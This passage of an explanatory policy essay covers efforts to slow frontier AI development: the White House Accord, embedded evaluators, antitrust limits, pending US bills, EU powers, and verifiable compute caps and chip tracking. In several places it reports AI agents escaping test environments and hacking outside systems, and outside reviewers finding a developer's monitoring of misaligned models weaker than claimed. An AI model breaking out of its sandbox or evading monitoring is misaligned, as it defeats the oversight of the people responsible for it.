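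Cheating is hard even to define when companies mean different things by pacing. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, signed the July letter. In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he said that most signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate". A company could speed up considerably and still keep such a pledge.

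Small doubts about each rival also add up. In the trust dilemma described earlier, waiting is the better choice once a developer is more than 50% confident that the other side will wait. Suppose a developer has four rivals, and one defection is enough to restart the race. If each rival independently has an 85% chance of keeping its pledge, the chance that all four do is 52%, and waiting is just worthwhile. At 80% each, the chance falls to 41%, and the developer does better to race.

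### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the accord covers today's frontier models.

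Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the text, which calls for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also ensure that models do not hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways.
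2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and sees that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

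None of the four layers limits pace, and a company could satisfy all of them while training new models as fast as its chips allow. The auditor checks whether controls are "operating as intended", which means a company whose controls are meant to do little could pass easily. The reports go to the company's own board, so rivals get little of the evidence they would need to trust one another.

Secrecy is a problem elsewhere in the government's voluntary program too. An executive order of 2 June led to a framework under which federal officials review frontier models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework, arguing that the process should be transparent. Some details of dangerous capabilities need to stay secret, but if the rules are secret too, a company can't judge whether its rivals face the same review.

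The accord also has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it a start. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated it as more of an accomplishment, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

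Trump then set up a task force to deal with the companies. It is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). In December the task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

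Companies that did not sign the accord, including Microsoft and Amazon, have made no commitments under it, and a signatory that withdraws breaks no law. A signatory that cheats might deceive an auditor for a while or ignore warnings from its own staff. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, such warnings should also reach independent directors, which would be an improvement if the directors were willing to overrule the executives.

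### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor who visits occasionally depends heavily on what the company chooses to show. An embedded evaluator is an outside inspector who works inside the company with access like an employee's. They could follow a project week to week, question researchers, and compare what the company tells the public with what its staff tell one another. If a company had promised to wait before using a new model in its research, an embedded evaluator would have a fair chance of noticing if it started early.

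Examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, already work full time at the largest national banks. They can demand internal records, and obstructing them can be a crime. If they find dangerous practices, the regulator can order the bank to stop, fine it or remove its managers. AI evaluators who enter a company by invitation have no such powers, and the company could end the arrangement.

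Strong powers don't help if supervisors don't use them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers, according to the Federal Reserve's review. Supervisors had seen many of the bank's weaknesses but didn't force it to correct them in time. An agreement to slow down would therefore need to settle in advance who acts on an evaluator's report and how quickly.

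Outside access to AI companies began to grow before the accord. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* summarizes the pilot, which assessed the dangers of AI agents that the companies used internally. Internal use matters especially for a slowdown because AI can speed up research long before the public sees a new model. Amodei writes that Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators.

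METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what outsiders can find. For one review, METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In another, for which Anthropic also shared non-public material, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that models automating research posed a very low risk of catastrophe.

The most informative review was METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. Anthropic had argued in a 186-page report in August that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently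 ruling out misalignment". Examples left out of the public version also led METR to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Outside reviewers can test an argument and find that private evidence is worse than public evidence, but they can't yet establish that a model is safe. METR was not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk, which makes its agreement less reassuring. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and a reviewer calls it low 95% of the time when it is low and 60% of the time when it is high. A favorable review then reduces the chance of high risk only from 10% to about 7%. If the reviewer called a high risk low only 10% of the time, a favorable review would reduce that chance to about 1%.

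Some promises about pace are easier to check than promises about safety. If a company promises to wait 14 days before using a new model in its research, evaluators can check its records and conduct without understanding the model's motives. But they need to know about all the company's projects and computers, so technical checks on compute would help. The company could also get around the promise, without breaking its exact terms, by using a slightly different model.

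### When competition law stands in the way

Antitrust law also makes it difficult for companies to slow down together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements against the harm to competition, but they condemn some, such as agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output, without considering any justification. A joint method for testing models would probably count as an ordinary industry standard, but a promise to postpone better models looks much more like a limit on output. It is uncertain how a court would classify such a promise.

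The penalties are large enough to make company lawyers cautious. A criminal conviction can bring a fine of $100 million or more for a company and up to ten years in prison for an individual. Customers and competitors who prove that an illegal agreement harmed them can recover three times their losses.

Companies that agree to slow down for safety may still violate antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that barred engineers from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The court rejected this defense because Congress had already decided in favor of competition, and companies could not make their own exceptions.

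European law is more explicit, since it names limits on "technical development" among the agreements it prohibits. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on technology that cleaned diesel exhaust better than the law required. An AI slowdown would hold back a potentially dangerous product rather than a safer one. But it would also involve rivals jointly restricting development, so American companies that sell in Europe would have to consider European law too.

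Companies may still act alone and respond to what rivals do in public. They run a greater antitrust risk if they announce that they will wait as long as their rivals do too. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper inserts, for using a call with investors to invite its only rival to end a price war. Anthropic avoided this problem, whether or not it meant to, by adopting the short wait unconditionally and asking Congress to impose the longer one on everyone.

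Informal government approval does not protect an agreement from antitrust law. In the 1930s, oil companies bought up surplus gasoline to support prices, and later argued that federal officials had known about the purchases and approved them. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that this approval gave the companies no immunity, because Congress had set out a formal way to obtain immunity. The White House Accord's regular meetings on safety standards are probably lawful, but Trump's signature would not protect companies that agreed on release dates there.

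Companies have three main ways to reduce the danger. The first is to ask the Justice Department for a review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed agreement. The process can be quick. In April 2020 the department took about a week to clear a request from several medical suppliers to cooperate during the pandemic. But the department can change its mind, and its letter does not stop state governments, foreign regulators or private plaintiffs from suing.

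An antitrust exemption passed by Congress protects companies better. One existing law limits damages for registered research ventures and standards bodies but gives them no immunity. The Defense Production Act goes further. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defense, and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims for actions within the agreement. The attorney general must first find that an arrangement less harmful to competition would not serve the purpose. The government has used this power for medical supplies. To use it for an AI slowdown, officials would have to argue that slower development helps national defense, which would be hard for an administration that talks about winning the AI race.

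An antitrust exemption lets companies cooperate but doesn't require them to, so a company that refuses can keep racing. It helps more against cheating, because companies could put their promises in an enforceable contract. For example, each could deposit $1 billion with a neutral party and lose it if evaluators confirmed a violation.

The third way is a government order. If a law requires every developer to wait, each can simply obey it without any agreement with the others. Companies can legally lobby for such a law together, since the courts protect joint petitions to the government. An order also binds companies that would never volunteer, which no review letter or exemption can do.

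### A law that binds the careless developer

In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation, whereas its earlier plan put an international agreement first. A domestic law can take effect without China's consent, and it could give the government the inspectors and legal powers it would later need to comply with an international agreement.

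In November, Amodei proposed five principles for such a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The first three would mostly give outsiders better information. The speed limit is the waiting period described earlier. The government would also gain the power to block risky training. That power matters most for a careless developer, which could otherwise keep training while passing its tests slowly or badly.

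He wants federal law to set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable when a lack of reasonable care causes harm, even if they complied with the law. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the news site Transformer, describes three major proposals in Congress for regulating frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None had become law by early December.

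| Proposal | What it adds | How a careless developer might continue |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Federal oversight without binding safety standards | It could dispute whether its model is dangerous, since no fixed standard settles the matter |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | It could use an unreleased model for its own research until the regulator intervened |
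| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions, and possible limits on capability growth | It would have 18 months before most of the measures began |

The FRONTIER Act could stop a careless developer if the regulator had good evidence and was willing to act. The version introduced in July included a power to suspend a model's development as well as its deployment, according to the think tank FAI, which considers the bill unusually promising. The Act also has the clearest bipartisan origins. Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors of the July version.

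Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would more reliably prevent a dangerous release, because the developer would need permission first. It would do less to prevent recursive self-improvement, which could happen entirely inside a company. The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three at controlling the pace of development. Its limits on capability growth could apply even to a developer that had not yet caused harm, and its evaluators could look for violations before release.

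The draft bill's weakness is that it would take effect too late. If Congress passed it in March 2027, most of its measures would begin in September 2028, long after the 6 to 12 months within which Amodei feared a catastrophic failure. The bill would be far more useful if the evaluators and the power to block models were in place earlier, even if detailed standards took longer.

Any of these laws would also need capable officials. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that required testing before release binds companies only as far as CAISI, the government's testing center, can keep up with new models. It suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are roughly five frontier companies to cover.

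The political outlook is mixed. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and that their leaders want legislation. But Trump opposes new federal rules, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house.

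In the meantime, states provide much of the binding law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will influence AI governance elsewhere. The law can expose carelessness, but it caps fines at $1 million per violation and gives the state no general power to halt training.

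This is why preemption, the power of federal law to override state law, became a central dispute. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the FRONTIER Act's parent draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. The July bill would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

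### Europe's hold on foreign developers

The European Union can already act against American and Chinese developers that offer models in its market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026).

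The threat of losing market access may deter companies more than fines do. Suppose a developer could earn an extra $2 billion by breaking a rule, and regulators catch half of all violators. A fine would have to exceed $4 billion to remove the incentive. A fine of 3% of annual revenue would be that large only for a company with revenue above $133 billion. Losing hundreds of millions of potential European customers could cost a smaller company much more than the fine.

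The first test may come soon. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps within the month, after their AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research covers such testing. If they are right, Europe has little control over the work that matters most in a slowdown. A developer could also keep a model out of Europe while using it to build the next one at home. Europe's powers therefore cannot reliably stop careless research, although they do make careless products less profitable.

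### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks calls Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. A large company can afford evaluators, lawyers and months of testing more easily than a new competitor can, so strict rules may protect its position. Anthropic also has a lot to protect, since Basu reports that its leaked plans for a stock market listing laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

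This charge fits parts of the plan poorly. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm and states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and an established company would normally seek neither. A waiting period for significantly more capable models would also seriously hurt a company at the frontier, because it would delay the company's use of its most valuable research tool, the new model. The charge fits the testing and auditing rules better, because their fixed costs burden smaller companies most. Congress could reduce that burden by limiting the rules to the few companies at the frontier and paying for the tests itself. It could also let an agency independent of the industry choose the evaluators.

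Jensen Huang disputes the need for any slowdown. He signed the accord, but told reporters afterward that there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". In his view, companies can make AI safer while also making it more capable. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, so a slowdown could hurt its sales, but that doesn't make him wrong. Better models can help researchers find flaws in AI systems.

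But safety research may not keep up with capabilities. Three of the accord's six signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, disclosed incidents in 2026 in which their models reached systems outside their tests, although all three were already working on safety. Huang's view would be convincing if safeguards were regularly ready before the capabilities that required them. Outside evaluators could check whether they are. If the evaluators found safeguards falling behind, a company that shared Huang's confidence would have little reason to wait voluntarily, and only a binding rule would make it wait.

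## Choosing limits that outsiders can check

An inspector would have no way to measure compliance with a rule against "dangerous advances" in AI. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and by the time testers find out, the developer has a model it can copy. A workable rule therefore limits something outsiders can observe earlier, such as the compute used in training.

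Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, work through several examples of turning an aim into a test. For a limit on compute, the steps are roughly these:

1. The aim is that nobody builds a dangerously more capable model.
2. The rule is that nobody uses more than a set amount of compute to train one.
3. The claim is that a particular data center did no training of that size this year.
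4. The test is whether the center's records explain what its chips did, with too few unexplained hours left over for a forbidden run.

Even perfect records would not guarantee the aim, because a developer may find a way to build a dangerous model with less compute. Every checkable limit has a gap like this, and the parties have to choose which gaps they can accept. American and Chinese researchers have begun to study such choices together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how to turn goals into concrete claims, and groups the ways of checking those claims into oversight, proofs and infrastructure.

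### Five kinds of limit

| Limit | What would show a breach | What it fails to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the compute of a training run | Chip records that show a larger run, or many chip-hours that nobody can explain | Gains from better algorithms, distillation or running a model for longer |
| Cap on chips at an unmonitored site | More chips at the site than the cap allows | Training spread over several small sites |
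| Wait before a new model may do AI research | Logs of the model doing such research too early | Research by people and older models |
| Ban on some kinds of research | Papers, code, or testimony from staff | Small secret teams, and ideas that nobody writes down |
| Required safety case | Training or release without an approved case | An approved case that is wrong |

The usual unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a rule applies. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), the EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 covers developers who train above 10²⁶. Both laws allow training above their thresholds.

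Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, supports monitoring training compute in the near term because a large training run needs chips, power and coordination, and leaves evidence before the model is complete. But Daley regards compute as a warning sign and a poor long-term measure of capability. A model can solve harder problems by running longer on each one, and *Beyond Training* (2026) found no existing threshold rule that places a duty on this use of compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises a similar problem with fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training.

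The same paper cites Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". That is a fair objection to an agreement that relies on thresholds alone. It applies less if governments use a threshold only to decide which models need a closer look, as *Beyond Training* recommends.

A cap on chips is simpler to check. An inspector who finds 40 chips at a site where the rule allows 16 has found a breach, regardless of what the chips were used for.

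A wait before a new model may do AI research, like the ones Amodei proposes, directly addresses the danger of recursive self-improvement. An embedded evaluator could check it in its own country, but a foreign inspector would find it much harder. The inspector would have to distinguish AI research from ordinary programming. The work might also happen almost anywhere because, as Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window*, a model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few.

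Research bans cover what compute caps leave out, but they are the most intrusive of the five limits because inspectors have to learn what scientists are working on. If they succeed, it will probably be because few people do this research. The treaty draft discussed below puts the research staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, so a government that moved dozens of them into a secret project might have trouble hiding it. A handful of people working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to notice.

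A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Limits based on safety cases come closest to the real aim because they address danger directly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) discusses an AI Futures Project scenario in which unrestrained development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, the chance falls to about 40%. These numbers are judgments, and they assume that assessors can estimate the risk reasonably well. Scher and Thiergart think that approval of safety cases might be the ideal basis for international rules, but they use compute thresholds instead because the field understands AI safety too poorly. METR's doubts about Anthropic's risk report support their caution.

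The two caps are the best place for rival states to start, because an outsider can check them without understanding the models. Safety cases and waiting periods are better suited to domestic regulators, who can question staff and read internal documents.

### The MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has written a full treaty text around such caps. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, while people continue to use existing AI. These are its rules for training:

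| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer hands over its code and data beforehand, uses only approved techniques, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

A technical body can grant exceptions, for example for medicine and self-driving cars. Further training has a separate limit because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many are open-weight, so a treaty can't stop people from running them, but it might stop large improvements.

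The 10²⁴ limit was strict even when MIRI proposed it. DeepSeek-V3, a model near the frontier in August 2025, took about three times as much compute to train. Scher and colleagues wanted a margin for error, and they describe all their numbers as best guesses that need further study.

The draft also requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to be in a declared facility, where inspectors can monitor it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

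The chip cap supports the training cap by making secret training slow. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, but chips in real training runs spend some of their time waiting for data. At 40% utilization, 16 H100s deliver about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and would take about five years to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, while a data center with 100,000 of them would take about seven hours.

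| H100 chips | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | How hard the site is to find, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | Likely to be challenging |
| 100 | 3 days | 10 months | May start to become quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Probably relatively easy |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Easy |

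Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would take two years, because they assume 50% utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast. Either way, one small site would be little use to a violator who wanted results quickly. Sites of around 1,000 chips are more worrying, because they could complete a forbidden run within a month and inspectors might not find them.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) define an enforcement method's "breaking point" as the threshold at which it stops working. They expect that as thresholds fall, the search for hidden sites will fail before either the tracking of new chips or the monitoring of declared ones. Satellites, for example, reliably find sites only above roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Setting a much lower limit in a treaty might therefore add little protection unless inspectors had other ways to find small sites.

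### How a fixed threshold erodes

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Estimates of the improvement range from 3 to 60 times a year, according to Barnett. At 3 times a year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. At 60 times a year, that drop would happen in less than 14 months. At 10²² FLOP, the developer would need no permission under the MIRI draft and could train the model on 16 chips in 18 days.

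The draft's numbers are already out of date. If efficiency triples each year, 10²⁴ FLOP now achieves what about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP did in August 2025, sixteen months ago. A limit that MIRI set below DeepSeek-V3 would therefore now allow models somewhat better than DeepSeek-V3. In the July 2026 version of the paper, Scher and colleagues still judged the plan technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that advances in AI could weaken it.

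Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress would. A jump like that could make a threshold that looked safe obsolete within a few months.

Distributed training, in which separate sites work on the same model, also weakens the chip cap. Rahman concludes that developers could use it to get around a limit of 16 H100s per site, and recommends adding a chip registry and a limit on memory.

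A fixed compute cap on its own therefore slows progress without stopping it, because developers get more out of each FLOP every year. That may be enough for an agreement to pace AI development, but an agreement to pause it also has to lower the cap or control research.

Under MIRI's draft treaty, the head of the technical body can change the thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lasts 30 days and then needs approval from the executive council, where the United States and China each have a veto. This is fast enough to respond to a sudden discovery, but either country could use its veto to restore the old threshold, perhaps because its own researchers made the discovery. The parties could avoid this by agreeing in advance that thresholds fall every year unless both countries vote to keep them.

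Lowering the thresholds can gain only a few years, however. If the chip cap fell threefold every year to match progress in algorithms, it would go from 16 chips to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. After two and a half years, a single H100 would exceed it. Scher and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, so their draft restricts research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. The restrictions also cover distributed training, better AI chips and entirely new approaches to AI, but not specialized work such as drug discovery. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months will need some restrictions of this kind.

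Erosion might be slower under a treaty than it has been so far. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes that restricting compute may therefore slow progress in algorithms too. But AI systems that can do research would speed up that progress and make restrictions on human researchers far less effective, so the caps would work better if governments adopted them before AI research is fully automated.

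### How good the checks must be

No inspection system catches every violation, so governments have to decide how much doubt they can accept. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to distinguish from earthquakes.

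As a starting point, suppose a country gains *G* if it cheats undetected and loses *L* if inspectors catch it, both compared with keeping the agreement. If the chance of detection is *p*, the expected gain from cheating is (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*, which is negative once *p* exceeds *G*/(*G* + *L*). If *G* is 10 and *L* is 30, that threshold is 25%. The expected gain is 2 at a 20% chance of detection and −2 at 30%.

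Gan's model of a pause between two countries gives a similar result. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances without being caught, and 1 if the other side discovers the cheating and resumes the race. Cheating therefore gains 0.7 or loses 1.5, so a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter it. These payoffs are illustrative, and the result covers only whether cheating is worth trying. At that detection rate, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, which may be too high for a government that fears a single success could be catastrophic.

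The more a country could gain by cheating, the higher the chance of detection must be to deter it. If *G* were 90 instead of 10, that chance would have to exceed 75%, and a government that expected superintelligence to give it permanent dominance might accept almost any risk of getting caught. The formula also applies only if *L* is certain once inspectors find a violation. If other countries would punish only half the violations they discovered, the 25% in the first example would rise to 50%, assuming a country that goes unpunished keeps the full gain.

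Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. If three independent checks each catch 30% of cheats, the chance that all three miss a cheat is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so together they catch about 66%. The figure is lower if the checks tend to fail together. If all three rely on the same company's records, one convincing forgery might defeat them all, and the chance of detection could be as low as 30%. For the same reason, a tip from an employee adds more to a check of power use than a second reading of the same meter.

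Extra checks also raise more false alarms. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes two errors an inspector can make: accusing someone who obeyed the rules and missing someone who broke them. If three checks each wrongly flag 5% of honest sites, together they flag about 14%. A country with 100 honest sites would have about 14 wrongly flagged per round. The MIRI draft normally allows only 20 special inspections of suspected sites per country each year, so false alarms could use up most of them.

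A fixed number of inspections creates another problem, because an opponent who counts them knows when none are left. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyzes an inspector who has fewer visits than periods to cover. If the inspector has one visit for two years and uses it in the first, the opponent can cheat safely in the second. The inspector does better by committing in advance to a random schedule. The 20 inspections in the MIRI draft would have the same weakness late in the year, although continuous monitoring of declared sites would limit the damage.

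### Catching a violation in time

Breakout time is how long a violator needs, from the start of a violation, to gain an advantage that others can't undo. Others have to detect the violation, confirm it and respond within that time. If breakout takes six months, inspectors who review records every three months may not notice a violation for three months. If confirming it takes another month and other countries need three more to restart their own programs, the response comes a month too late.

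Detection during training is much more useful than detection afterward. Daley writes that a system provides "information, not a warning" if it finds a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model. Barnett adds that nobody yet knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy. Annual visits therefore can't protect against a large data center that can break the 10²⁴ limit in an afternoon. A breakout to a decisive advantage would probably take much more training and research than crossing that limit, so continuous monitoring would give the other side most of that time to react. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that near-real-time checks make an agreement more stable because a defector has less chance to build a large lead.

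Under the MIRI draft, the executive council can order an inspection of a suspected site, and the host country must then give access within 24 hours. But the order needs the consent of both the United States and China, so either could indefinitely delay an inspection of its own sites.

Breakout time can also shrink while everyone complies with the agreement. In Gan's model, both countries stop advancing but continue to acquire chips, so a later violation starts with more compute. At the start of the pause, a country six months behind needs 12 months of secret work to catch up. If it starts a year into the pause, it needs 8.6 months, and if it starts after two years, it needs 5.7. Detecting a violation within ten months would therefore be soon enough at first but too late a year later.

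Faster detection requires more monitoring, and in Gan's example, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would stay worthwhile until at least month 32. After that, the planned 36-month pause would end before a violator could catch up. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for cooperation to be worthwhile even at the start. Gan's dates depend on assumed payoffs and costs, so they don't reliably predict how long a real treaty would last. The direction of the effect is more reliable, and it suggests that a long pause should limit the growth of compute as well as its use. The MIRI draft would let the executive council cap annual chip production.

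Scher and colleagues also considered destroying existing chips and the factories that make them, which might extend breakout time to a decade or more. They rejected this because it would take away the benefits of today's AI, and because they think inspectors can track chips and verify how their owners use them.

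## Finding and counting AI chips

A cap on compute affects only the computers that inspectors know about, so most proposals begin with a count of AI chips. Chips are easier to count than the other inputs to a frontier model. People can copy algorithms and data in seconds, and researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. But every AI chip comes from one of a few factories, and a large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity to run them.

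Inspectors could also look for data centers. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors should both track chips and search for data centers, but rely mainly on tracking chips. Secret data centers may be hard to find, and distributed training could let developers use several unremarkable sites instead of one large one. Chips are easier to account for when inspectors have tracked them since they left the factory.

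### The supply chain and its records

An AI chip passes through several companies before a developer can use it. At some stages, one to three firms do nearly all the work, as Koopmanschap and Barten describe in their taxonomy of enforcement methods. The last column of this table lists records that such firms would normally keep and that could be used to count chips.

| Stage | Main firms | Useful records |
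|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Huawei and a few others | Orders to factories, serial numbers, first buyers |
| Lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon | ASML, the only maker of the most advanced kind (EUV) | The location and service history of each machine |
| Fabrication | TSMC in Taiwan, for almost all advanced processors | Silicon wafers processed for each customer, and the share of chips that work |
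| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Memory stacks shipped, and to whom |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | Mostly TSMC | Finished chips |

Several of these firms handle parts of the same chip, so inspectors can check one firm's records against another's. Suppose each chip needs six memory stacks, the memory makers report shipping 6.3 million stacks, and the packaging plants report 1 million finished chips. Those chips account for 6 million stacks. The other 300,000 may be faulty or still in a warehouse, or they may be inside 50,000 chips that nobody reported. To hide those chips, companies in different countries would have to falsify their records in matching ways.

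Koopmanschap and Barten judge that tracking all new AI chips is technically feasible for governments today. They propose following each chip from the factory to a monitored site, assume that transfers to anywhere else are forbidden, and would halt production at any factory that refuses tracking. They leave out the considerable legal and political obstacles. The most important factories are in Taiwan, which China claims, so even deciding who may inspect them would be sensitive.

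### How a count would work

Each country first declares its AI chips, listing the type, serial number, owner and location of each. Inspectors then compare the list with production and sales records.

After that, the registry works like a bank account. Suppose a country declares one million chips, and over the next year its companies buy 200,000, export 50,000 and scrap 30,000. Inspectors should find 1.12 million. If they find only 1.1 million, 20,000 are missing. Nuclear inspectors, who do the same calculation with uranium and plutonium, call such a shortfall "material unaccounted for". The shortfall may be a clerical error, but 20,000 chips are enough for a large secret data center.

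Inspectors then visit the declared sites, tag the chips and set up cameras to make sure none leave. They can examine a random sample instead of every chip. If 100 of a site's 10,000 declared chips are missing or fake, a sample of 300 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

Resale and scrapping need rules too. A chip could stay registered to the seller until the buyer confirms receipt, so that someone is always responsible for it. Inspectors would have to witness the destruction of scrapped chips or collect the remains. Epoch AI counted about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If owners scrapped 5% of them a year, inspectors would otherwise have to rely on the owners' word for about a million chips annually.

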